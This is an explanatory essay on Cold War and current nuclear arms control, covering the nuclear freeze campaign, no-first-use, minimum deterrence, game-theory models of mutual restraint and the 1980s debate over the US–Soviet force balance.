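# Nuclear freeze, no-first-use and minimum deterrence: positions between unilateral disarmament and the arms race, and their counterparts in AI restraint

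## What lies between giving up nuclear weapons alone and building them without limit?

In the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons against each other between the late 1940s and the end of the Cold War. Some people in the West wanted their own country to give up its weapons regardless of what Moscow did, and others wanted it to stay ahead whatever it took. Three well-known positions lay between them. The nuclear freeze was a proposal that both superpowers stop all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and their delivery systems (the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry warheads), with each able to check on the other. No-first-use is a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. Minimum deterrence means keeping only as many weapons as a country needs to threaten unacceptable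 retaliation.

The argument continued after the Cold War. Nine countries held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

### The two ends

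Unilateral disarmament means giving up nuclear weapons without waiting for a rival to do the same. Its best-known advocate was Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which began in 1958 and wanted Britain to renounce its bomb regardless of what the Soviet Union did. Campaigners argued on moral grounds that threatening to burn cities is wrong even when the other side does it. They also argued on practical grounds that having the bomb makes a middling power a target, and that if every government waits for another to disarm first, none ever will. South Africa, which scrapped its six bombs around 1990, is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up.

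Many campaigners now put their hopes in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which, according to Erästö's *Revisiting 'Minimal Nuclear Deterrence'* (2022), rejects nuclear deterrence as inherently illegal and immoral. The treaty differs from unilateral disarmament in asking many states to act together, but it shares the same moral premise. Both proposals face the same obstacle, which is that most nuclear-armed governments believe their weapons protect them. Carnegie Endowment's *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents* (2020) points out that nobody can force such a government to disarm without risking the nuclear war that disarmers want to prevent. Some of these governments also fear invasion by ordinary armies, so nuclear disarmament by every other state wouldn't reassure them.

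At the other end were people who wanted superiority, a lead big enough to win a nuclear war or at least to convince the enemy that he would lose one. A more cautious group wanted only to avoid falling behind, so they matched each new Soviet weapon. The debate over the hydrogen bomb around 1950 shows their reasoning. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

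Some people still hold that outlook. The Carnegie Endowment calls them "escalation dominators" and cites the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who describe the United States as deliberately seeking the ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces, with missile defence, submarine hunting and cyber operations as well as nuclear strikes. The case for this has some merit. If deterrence fails, a country that can destroy most of the enemy's missiles saves many of its own people, and an enemy who expects to lose at every stage of a war has less reason to start one.

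The enemy responds to each advance, so both sides keep looking for a breakthrough that the other can't counter, and a crisis may arrive before either finds one. General John Hyten, then head of the American nuclear command, said in 2018 that a large exercise his staff had run ended "the same way every time", in global nuclear war. An exercise shows how a command's plans unfold, not what frightened presidents would do, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that political leaders in war games have been reluctant to start using nuclear weapons. Still, the result is some evidence against the belief that a country can control escalation by being stronger at each step.

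### The terms of the argument

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response so damaging that the attacker would rather not begin. Vladimir Putin made such a threat in a 2018 television film, saying he would order "reciprocal" strikes if Russian warning systems detected incoming nuclear missiles, although he accepted that the result would be a global catastrophe.

A threat to retaliate doesn't deter an attacker who can destroy all the weapons the victim would retaliate with. Weapons that would survive an attack and could still hit back are called a second-strike force. The usual example is a missile submarine hidden at sea. Erästö repeats an old theoretical claim that the smallest arsenal that could deter is two weapons, one that the enemy might destroy and one that he knows he can't. Governments want a larger margin than that, but she argues that whether weapons survive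 depends mainly on how a country hides and protects them, and less on how many it has.

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. An example would have been a Soviet salvo against every American missile silo, bomber base and submarine port at once. First use is broader and includes limited attacks. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a 2016 Russian publication that describes a limited nuclear strike intended to "sober up an aggressor" and bring him to negotiate. Such a strike would be first use, but it would not be a first strike in this sense because it would leave the enemy's arsenal standing.

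Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons and military forces rather than its cities. SIPRI reports that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in the north of the country. An American plan to strike those silos rather than Shanghai would be counterforce. Sparing cities is in a sense more humane, but threatening the other side's weapons gives it a reason to fire them early in a crisis, since they may not survive if it waits.

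Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's threat to use its weapons in defence of an ally. Germany has no nuclear weapons and relies on American ones through NATO. In 2025 it signalled that it would like similar arrangements with France and Britain. Allies complicate proposals for restraint, because a promise or a cut that suits the United States may alarm Germany.

Parity is rough equality between two arsenals, though the mix of weapons in each may differ. SIPRI (2026) estimated that in January 2026 the United States had 1,770 warheads deployed on missiles and at bomber bases and Russia had 1,796, which is nearly equal. With warheads in storage included, the figures were 3,700 and 4,400. Whether the two countries are equal therefore depends on what is counted, and negotiators have spent years on that question.

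Finally, verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. New START, the American–Russian treaty signed in 2010, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty's limits depended partly on what inspectors could check. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but, as Erästö explains, counted every bomber as carrying one, although bombers typically carry more. It did not limit warheads in storage. In 2021 both countries were within the limits, although Russia had a military stockpile of 4,495 warheads and the United States had 3,800.

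### Two questions that separate the middle positions

A nuclear freeze, no-first-use and minimum deterrence restrain different things, so it is misleading to rank such proposals from soft to hard, as people often do, with a freeze as a weaker disarmament and no-first-use as a weaker freeze. It helps to ask what each proposal restrains (building, use or numbers) and on what condition a country accepts the restraint (alone, if the rival does the same, or only after a treaty).

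| Position | What it restrains | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral disarmament | All possession | Alone |
| No-first-use | Use | A country can declare it alone |
| Minimum deterrence | Numbers | A country can choose it alone |
| Freeze | Building | Both sides together, with verification |
| Ceilings such as New START | Numbers deployed | After a treaty |
| Superiority, or matching every weapon | Nothing | None |

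A promise not to use nuclear weapons first doesn't limit how many a country builds. China has long made that promise, and SIPRI finds that it is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, to about 620 warheads. The freeze would have stopped both superpowers from producing more weapons, but it would have left thousands in place, along with every plan for using them. Minimum deterrence would shrink the arsenal, but its supporters disagree about whether the remaining weapons could be used in response to a conventional attack.

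The right-hand column is less settled than the middle one, since the same restraint can come with different conditions. India presents its small arsenal as its own choice, which leaves more money for conventional forces, whereas most proposals for an American minimum deterrent have involved Russia cutting as well. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) reports that China would like its own no-first-use promise to become a common policy of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and that critics call this idea unenforceable and possibly counterproductive.

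Governments can also agree on limits but disagree about the conditions for them. Putin offered to keep respecting New START's central limits after the treaty expired, to give the two sides time to negotiate a new one. President Trump turned him down, and his administration called for arms control that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). China has traditionally answered that the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. The same article urges the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain to freeze the size of their forces while they talk. This freeze would limit only numbers, which is less than the campaigners of the 1980s asked for.

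Waiting for a treaty is the most cautious condition for restraint, but treaties may achieve less than it assumes. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that the earlier Cold War agreements aimed at stability, and that neither superpower agreed to give up essential military capabilities. Reductions came when relations improved in the late 1980s and both governments reconsidered how many weapons they needed, and treaties then formalized those reductions. On this reading, treaties are much better at locking in restraint that governments already want than at making them want it.

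### A two-player example

To see why restraint might need conditions, suppose two rival states each choose whether to show restraint or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one state's payoffs, where higher numbers are better. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival restrains, a state gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better either way, so both states race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma. Goodwill doesn't help, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. Enforcement does help, because a penalty of more than 1 for racing makes restraint the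 better choice in both cases.

When the game repeats indefinitely, the rival's response can be the penalty for cheating. Suppose each state holds back until it sees the other race, and then races forever. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while a state that stays honest gets 3 every round. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. Staying honest is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 1/3. If the cheat can hide for two rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.58. Verification matters in this model because it shortens the time a state can gain from cheating.

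If racing alone is instead worth only 2, perhaps because the lead is expensive and frightens the neighbour, mutual restraint becomes each state's favourite outcome. Jervis, following Rousseau, calls this game the Stag Hunt, in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but any one of them may run off after a rabbit. If the rival shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half, so a state needs confidence that its rival will show restraint more than it needs a penalty for racing.

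How confident a state must be that the other side will restrain itself depends on how much it loses if it is wrong. If the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 0.5, the required probability falls from one half to one third. Jervis makes the same point without numbers, arguing that states that can withstand being cheated, or that a surprise attack can't destroy, may wait and see what others do. A secure second-strike force gives a state some of this ability to wait. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, racing still has the higher payoff, by 4 to 3 if the other side restrains itself and by 1 to 0.5 if it races.

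Much of the dispute over the middle positions is about which of these games the superpowers were playing. Someone who thinks the Soviet leaders would rather race alone than see both sides stop will ask for inspectors and penalties first. If the Soviet leaders would rather both sides stopped, a public act of restraint may be enough to make them confident that they can stop too.

The psychologist Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, proposed that by then the arms race was a Perceptual Dilemma, in which each side likes mutual reductions best but believes that the other would most like to arm alone. In the numbers above, each state has the Stag Hunt's payoffs but believes its rival has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each therefore expects its rival to race, and races too. Both end up with a payoff of 1, and each takes the other's weapons as proof that it was right about its rival.

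Plous's evidence is suggestive but indirect. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) used political declarations from both sides and survey answers from the US Senate and from people standing in for Soviet elites. For the later article, he asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred. Politicians seldom admit in surveys that they want to dominate the world, and outsiders' estimates of leaders' preferences can be wrong.

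An older way to lose sight of restraint is to leave it off the list of options. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border, before Russia did. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, weighed Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but never considered that neither might build, and concluded that Britain should.

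### Main events, 1945 to 2026

- **1945:** American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people.
- **1949:** The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon on 29 August.
- **1962:** The Cuban Missile Crisis brought the superpowers to the edge of nuclear war.
- **1964:** China tested its first bomb and promised never to use one first.
- **1972:** The superpowers signed SALT I, after talks that had begun in 1969.
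- **Early 1980s:** The freeze campaign spread across the United States.
- **1987:** Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, the first to eliminate a whole category of nuclear weapons.
- **1991:** START I limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 delivery vehicles.
- **2002:** The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.
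- **2010:** The United States and Russia signed New START, which they extended in 2021.
- **5 February 2026:** New START expired, as Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, recorded that week.
- **19 November 2026:** Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev formula of 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and announced talks on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals.

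## What did the freeze campaign ask for, and what came of it?

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, devised the freeze proposal in 1979, when much of the American peace movement wanted the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. She had entered the field in 1968, when she took a temporary job in Stockholm as a typist at SIPRI, then a new institute, and found that anybody could read the literature she was typing. She decided to learn as much about the military as government experts knew and to teach it to the public.

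The historian Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear organisation, and the religious groups behind it were already promoting a moratorium in which the United States alone would halt production and deployment. Forsberg told activists at the organisation's annual meeting in December 1979 that if they made their moratorium bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." She had earlier wanted to pair the freeze with an end to military intervention abroad, but left that out of the speech.

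Forsberg explained her reasoning in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987). Peace groups were small and divided, and their demands ranged from cancelling one weapon to abolishing all of them. She thought that neither small nor utopian demands motivated people, and that proposals binding only the United States put them off. A halt by both superpowers was a bigger demand than cancelling one weapon, a smaller one than abolishing them all, and fair to both countries. She believed that audiences who heard only about the horrors of nuclear war fell into despair, so campaigners also had to offer them a practical first step.

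The difficulties of SALT II, the arms treaty that President Carter had sent to the Senate that year, made Forsberg more impatient. The treaty limited the next generation of weapons without cancelling any of them, yet it met strong resistance, and Carter stopped seeking a vote after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. She concluded that senators who favoured arms control needed a public movement behind them.

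### What the freeze would have stopped and allowed

In April 1980, Forsberg's institute and three religious peace organisations published her four-page statement, "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She gave more detail in a Scientific American article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, in November 1982. Nobody ever wrote an authoritative full text of the proposal, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, and local versions differed. The table gives Forsberg's version, which the campaign's leaders generally supported.

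| | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Making uranium-235 and plutonium for weapons | Running enough reactors, under safeguards, to replace decayed tritium |
| Warheads | Testing, fabrication and assembly | Maintaining existing warheads |
| Missiles | Testing, producing and deploying missiles built to carry nuclear warheads | Repair, or replacement with the same type |
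| Aircraft | New types, and additional aircraft, built mainly to deliver nuclear weapons | Repair, or replacement with the same type |
| Submarines | Nothing, as long as they carried only existing missiles | One-for-one replacement |
| Non-nuclear defences | Nothing beyond the 1972 limits on missile defence | Air defence and anti-submarine forces |

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen in thermonuclear weapons, has a half-life of about 12 years. A strict ban on making nuclear material would therefore have disarmed both sides slowly and unpredictably as the tritium decayed. Freeze supporters wanted negotiators to choose which weapons to remove, so they would have allowed enough production to keep existing weapons working.

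The proposal depended on a distinction between maintaining a weapon and modernising it. An air force could replace a bomber's worn-out parts or a missile's guidance components, but it couldn't use the repair to introduce a better weapon. Supporters pointed to the last B-52 bombers, which the US Air Force received between 1960 and 1962 and expected to keep flying through the 1990s as long as it had spare parts. If those ran out, manufacturers could open new production lines to make more. Supporters thought forces could last 20 or 30 years this way, although they admitted it might cause political difficulties.

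Forsberg included production in the freeze because a ban on deployment alone would have let each side stockpile missiles and deploy them quickly if the agreement collapsed. The ban on making warheads would also have prevented either side from recycling old ones into newer models. She argued that a complete halt would be easier to check with satellites and inspectors than a partial one, though critics disputed this.

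Fighter-bombers and cruise missiles were harder to fit into a freeze because they can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Freeze supporters suggested allowing new ones only in conventional versions, allowing one-for-one replacements, or exempting the vehicles and freezing only their warheads. They conceded that inspectors would have trouble telling a conventional version from a nuclear one.

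The campaign wanted reductions to follow the halt. Forsberg complained that President Reagan misrepresented the freeze as a wish to keep the existing number of weapons. She wanted to stop new types first and then cut what remained. She thought Reagan was offering token cuts while the new types went ahead.

### From town meetings to Congress

The organisers planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups and the wider public, and to enter electoral politics by 1984. Local enthusiasts in western Massachusetts moved faster and put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Reagan won the presidency on the same day, and Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that 30 of the 33 communities in the area that backed him also backed the freeze. At that point many voters saw no conflict between supporting Reagan and supporting the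 freeze.

To stay respectable, the national campaign turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and set up its headquarters in St Louis, in the Midwest. The national press paid almost no attention until early 1982, when Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in Congress. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in the country up to then.

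That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. It won in every state but Arizona and in all but three of the localities. In California, Reagan's home state, it passed by only 52 to 48 per cent, after supporters had spent about $2 million on advertising.

Polls were more favourable. Five surveys in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent for the freeze and 20 per cent against, almost the same as six surveys the year before. The support may have been less firm than it looked. In a Newsweek poll in March 1982, 60 per cent were in favour but 43 per cent hadn't heard of the campaign, so at least a few people supported a freeze without knowing about the campaign for one.

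The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, published the day after the November 1982 referendums, argued that voters had used a yes-or-no question to express a general hope for less nuclear danger. It added that Americans had consistently opposed agreements that would leave their country inferior or rely on the Soviet Union to police itself. Heritage, a conservative research group, was campaigning against the freeze, but its point is consistent with the polls. Voters liked a mutual, verifiable freeze, so their support didn't show whether the Soviet Union would accept one or whether inspectors could enforce it.

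The wording was weaker in Congress. California's ballot measure called on both countries to "immediately halt" testing, production and deployment. The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, which had no legal force, said that they should "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze. Reagan rejected even this, saying that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", and backed a rival resolution that called for reductions first and a freeze afterwards.

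In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a version closer to Reagan's position. If one supporter had switched sides, the replacement would have failed on a tie. Reagan then said that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, though the FBI and the CIA had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

The Democrats gained seats that November, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Opponents lacked the votes to defeat it, so they delayed it for weeks and added amendments. One would end the freeze if reductions didn't follow within a set period. Others called for a "vigorous" programme of weapons research and safety improvements and for American nuclear forces that could better survive an attack. Those aims were hard to reconcile with a ban on modernisation. The final text also covered air defences,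 which Forsberg had deliberately left alone. Supporters said they had won because the freeze still came before reductions, while opponents claimed victory because of the conditions attached to it.

Within weeks Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads that could each strike a separate target. Forsberg considered it a weapon for fighting a nuclear war, with no role in retaliation, and said that the vote "tore up" the movement, since some of the same members had just voted for the freeze. The vote also undid one of the campaign's few practical successes. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the campaign with Congress's refusal, in December 1982, to pay for immediate production of the missile. They called this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. But Congress had only held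 the money back, and the refusal lasted about five months.

The Republican-controlled Senate never passed the freeze. On 31 October 1983 it voted 58 to 40 to set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment to a debt-ceiling bill. Freeze supporters had expected to lose and mainly wanted every senator's position on record before the election year.

In December 1983 the campaign changed its demand, asking Congress to cut off funds for testing warheads, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, provided that the Soviet Union halted the same activities. Talks on a complete freeze would follow. Members of Congress could no longer support the freeze and vote for the MX, as the earlier resolutions had allowed, and support in Congress fell. Some of the 278 votes had come from members who liked the freeze as a statement but would not give up a weapon for it.

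By the spring of 1984 the freeze was one of several arms control proposals in Congress. The Democratic Party adopted it in its platform, and its presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, promised to pursue it. But he didn't make arms control a central issue, and Reagan won easily. Forsberg blamed Democratic leaders for taking the advice of traditional arms control experts who thought the freeze unworkable. Public feeling had also hardened after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983. A month later Moscow formally proposed a freeze at the United Nations, but the proposal attracted little attention in the United States. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace organisation, SANE.

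### Did the campaign change American policy?

Reagan never negotiated a bilateral freeze. The MX, the Trident II submarine missile and the B-1 bomber entered service, though Forsberg's proposal would have stopped all three. Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the campaign changed policy in other ways.

Wittner makes the strongest claim, that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. He relies largely on timing and on what leaders said. Reagan came to office with officials who talked of fighting and winning a nuclear war. In April 1982, a month after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war cannot be won, a line he and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted jointly in 1985. In the autumn of 1983 he told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons to the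 Soviet leader. This remark is better evidence than the change in public rhetoric, because Reagan was speaking privately and linked the idea to political pressure.

Wittner also quotes Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, as saying that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar organisations. Gorbachev met Western campaigners often, and Wittner credits their advice for his agreement to remove medium-range missiles from Europe and for several other steps, including a halt to Soviet nuclear tests. But Gorbachev had reasons to flatter Western peace groups, and his remark doesn't distinguish the freeze campaign from the others. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* supports a version of this argument with research in Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers. The book is about the influence of transnational peace movements, including scientists'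 and physicians' organisations with direct contacts in the Soviet Union, so it would be a stretch to credit the American referendums with their achievements.

Other scholars explain Reagan's change by his own beliefs. Maar cites books by Paul Lettow and by Martin and Annelise Anderson that portray Reagan as having long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Some of Wittner's evidence also fits this account. Shultz and other officials were horrified by Reagan's talk of abolition, which suggests the idea was his own. In late 1981, before the freeze had reached Congress, Reagan had already offered to cancel new American medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The INF Treaty of 1987 did much the same.

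But that early offer may not have been sincere. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who writes that most observers at the time saw it as a way to stall arms control. Reagan had also opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. He could have hated nuclear weapons and still needed political pressure before he would negotiate about them.

Maar argues that the campaign mattered, and uses White House records to show how closely Reagan's staff watched it. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide argued that the administration had to adopt "freeze language" to draw people away from the movement. A working group sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. The memos show that the White House worried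 about public opinion, but they are weaker evidence that it changed its weapons policy, since most of them are about how to defeat the campaign.

The campaign may even have encouraged a weapons programme that it opposed. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. Forsberg believed he did so because his attacks on the freeze had failed. Maar notes that the physicist Edward Teller had written to Reagan in July 1982 recommending defensive technology as "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. But Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons could also explain his interest. Once he was promising to make people safe from nuclear war, the campaign found it harder to present itself as the only alternative to the arms race.

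In *How to Save the World*, the political scientist Meyer writes that this dispute is hard to settle because politicians rarely admit that protesters influenced them, especially on national security, so their memoirs and interviews are poor evidence. He looks instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protest, and credits anti-nuclear movements with "modest wins", usually much less than they demanded. Governments often respond to protest by opening arms control talks, which makes the problem look manageable, and supporters drift away. The arms race can then continue with less opposition. After the 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, the two countries tested underground, and the number of tests rose. Meyer still thinks the talks Reagan resumed helped Gorbachev continue his reforms.

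Meyer also gives organisers limited credit for the growth of such movements, arguing that protest tends to spread when experts and politicians disagree about policy and the losing side appeals to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) similarly gave the administration "ironic" credit for provoking the revolt with its rhetoric and weapons orders. Forsberg disagreed, and the Massachusetts votes of 1980 show that the campaign began before Reagan took office. But it grew into a mass movement in late 1981 and 1982, after his officials had begun to talk publicly about surviving a nuclear war.

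Knopf's *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) used statistical analysis and case studies to examine American decisions to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, so its evidence does not depend on one president's motives. It found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of those decisions. Reagan's record fits this pattern, since he announced on 31 May 1982, less than three months after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, that strategic arms talks would open in June. But the finding concerns decisions to negotiate, and negotiations can go on for years without an agreement. The campaign probably helped persuade Reagan to negotiate, but the case that it produced the later treaties is weaker, since they also needed a Soviet leader who wanted them.

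### Freeze offers before and since

Governments had proposed freezes long before Forsberg did. In 1964 the United States offered the Soviet Union a partial freeze on the number and characteristics of offensive and defensive strategic nuclear vehicles. Moscow rejected the offer because it would have kept the Soviet Union in an inferior position. In 1970, during the first SALT talks, the US Senate passed a resolution urging the president to propose that both countries suspend development of all strategic nuclear weapons. By then, the Soviet Union had built up its missile force.

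By 1982 the roles had reversed. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, endorsed a freeze that May, and Reagan objected that it would leave the United States behind. A freeze preserves the existing balance, so a government that believes it is behind has a reason to refuse even if it would like the race to end. Forsberg argued that the two sides had reached parity, and much of the debate over her proposal was about whether she was right.

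The idea returned in October 2020, when New START had less than four months to run. President Trump's negotiators wanted a freeze on all American and Russian warheads, including the short-range weapons and stored warheads that the treaty didn't cover. On 20 October, Russia offered to extend the treaty for a year and freeze the total number of warheads for the same period, provided the United States added no further demands. The US State Department welcomed the offer and said it was ready to complete a verifiable agreement at once.

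Verification was the kind of further demand that Moscow had ruled out. Earlier treaties had relied largely on counting missiles, bombers and submarines, which are easier to see than warheads in a bunker. The two governments had no agreed way to count those warheads, and they signed no agreement before Trump left office. In February 2021 his successor, Joe Biden, agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend New START for five years without a warhead freeze.

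The extended treaty had weakened well before it expired in 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. Because no replacement was agreed, both countries could then increase their deployed forces by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers.

A new freeze would also have to deal with China, which demands that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This demand resembles the Soviet objection of 1964, since a halt at existing levels, such as the five-power freeze that the Arms Control Association proposes, would preserve the American and Russian lead.

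## Would a freeze have made the two sides safer?

The American debate over whether a freeze would be safe started with a disagreement about which side was ahead. Supporters thought the two arsenals were roughly equal and wanted to stop before either side deployed missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's forces. Reagan thought the Soviets were ahead and wanted to catch up before any freeze. Both camps could cite correct figures because the two countries had built very different forces.

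Most of the figures below come from the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), usually called the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, the retired general Brent Scowcroft. Reagan appointed it that January to decide the future of America's land-based missiles. The figures for throw-weight, which is how much weight a missile can carry in warheads and the compartment that holds them, come from the Heritage Foundation.

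| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,047 | nearly 1,400 |
| Warheads on those missiles | about 2,150 | more than 5,000 |
| Missile submarines | 34 | 62 |
| Missiles on submarines | 568 | 950 |
| Warheads on submarines | about 5,000 | almost 2,000 |
| Strategic bombers | about 330 | about 150 |
| Missile throw-weight, millions of pounds | 3.3 | 12.0 |

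The United States had more warheads in total, about 9,000 against 7,000 to 7,500, but the Soviet Union had more missiles, and they were newer. More than half of the Soviet land-based missiles had entered service after the last American one. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) noted in *Nuclear Freeze*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, that a ban on new weapons would therefore leave the United States more uncertain about its ageing equipment.

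The size of the Soviet lead depended partly on which bombers people counted. The Heritage Foundation included medium-range aircraft, which gave the Soviet Union 835 bombers and a lead of more than 1.6 to 1 in missiles and bombers combined. The Commission left out the Backfire, a bomber whose range the two governments had long disputed, and its figures gave a lead of about 1.3 to 1.

Heritage also compared the damage each arsenal could do to cities. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its explosive yield, so analysts raise each warhead's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds and add up the results. The Soviet total was 8,440 and the American total 2,107, which Heritage took as proof of Soviet superiority. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) put the amount needed to devastate either country at 400. On these figures, the United States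 had more than five times the amount it needed, although a surprise attack would have destroyed some of it.

Supporters of the freeze also pointed out that about two-thirds of Soviet warheads sat on land-based missiles, most of them in fixed silos, while about three-quarters of American warheads were on submarines and bombers. Senator Alan Cranston told a forum in March 1982 that no responsible military expert would trade the American arsenal for the Soviet one.

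The Commission accepted that a nuclear imbalance would matter little on its own unless it was large enough to tempt someone into starting a war. But it worried that Soviet leaders thought being ahead was valuable and would therefore take more risks in a crisis. That worry is hard to test, and even American views on the value of superiority changed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) notes that Henry Kissinger, who advised the Commission, dismissed nuclear superiority as meaningless in 1974 but by 1979 thought American superiority had been valuable.

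### The window of vulnerability

Reagan argued that a freeze would prevent the United States from closing a "window of vulnerability". As Lowenthal and Freedman describe the usual version of the vulnerability argument, Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike, and the Soviet Union would still have enough weapons to deter the United States from retaliating.

The first half of this was plausible. If Soviet planners had aimed two warheads at each of the 1,047 American silos, they would have used about 2,100 of the 5,000 or more warheads on their land-based missiles. The Commission agreed that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the silos with only part of its force, and that the United States could not do the same.

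The second half was weaker. The Heritage Foundation itself expected that a surprise attack would destroy most of the land-based missiles, most of the bombers and almost half of the missile submarines. The surviving submarines would have carried roughly 2,500 warheads or more. People who took the window seriously replied that submarine missiles weren't accurate enough to destroy silos and bunkers. A president could have used them only on cities, knowing that Soviet missiles would then destroy American cities, so he might have given in.

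To attack on that basis, Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country on the assumption that a president would do nothing after some 2,000 nuclear explosions on American soil. Lowenthal and Freedman thought that the main fear was of the political pressure the Soviet Union could exert by being able to attack, more than of an attack itself. Reagan confused the argument in March 1982 when he said that the danger was the Soviet ability to absorb American retaliation and strike again. Even some people who believed in the window of vulnerability criticised him for that.

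In April 1983 the Commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing silos in Wyoming, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, although it had just described such silos as vulnerable. Its justification, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs*, was that one part of the force can depend on another for its survival.

Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could have hit American bomber bases in much less time than missiles from Soviet territory needed to reach the silos. If the Soviet Union had launched both at once, explosions at the bomber bases would have warned the United States in time to fire its land-based missiles. If it had timed both to land together, the earlier launch from Soviet territory would have given the bombers time to take off. The silos and bombers would lose this protection if the Soviet Union could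 promptly threaten both at the same time.

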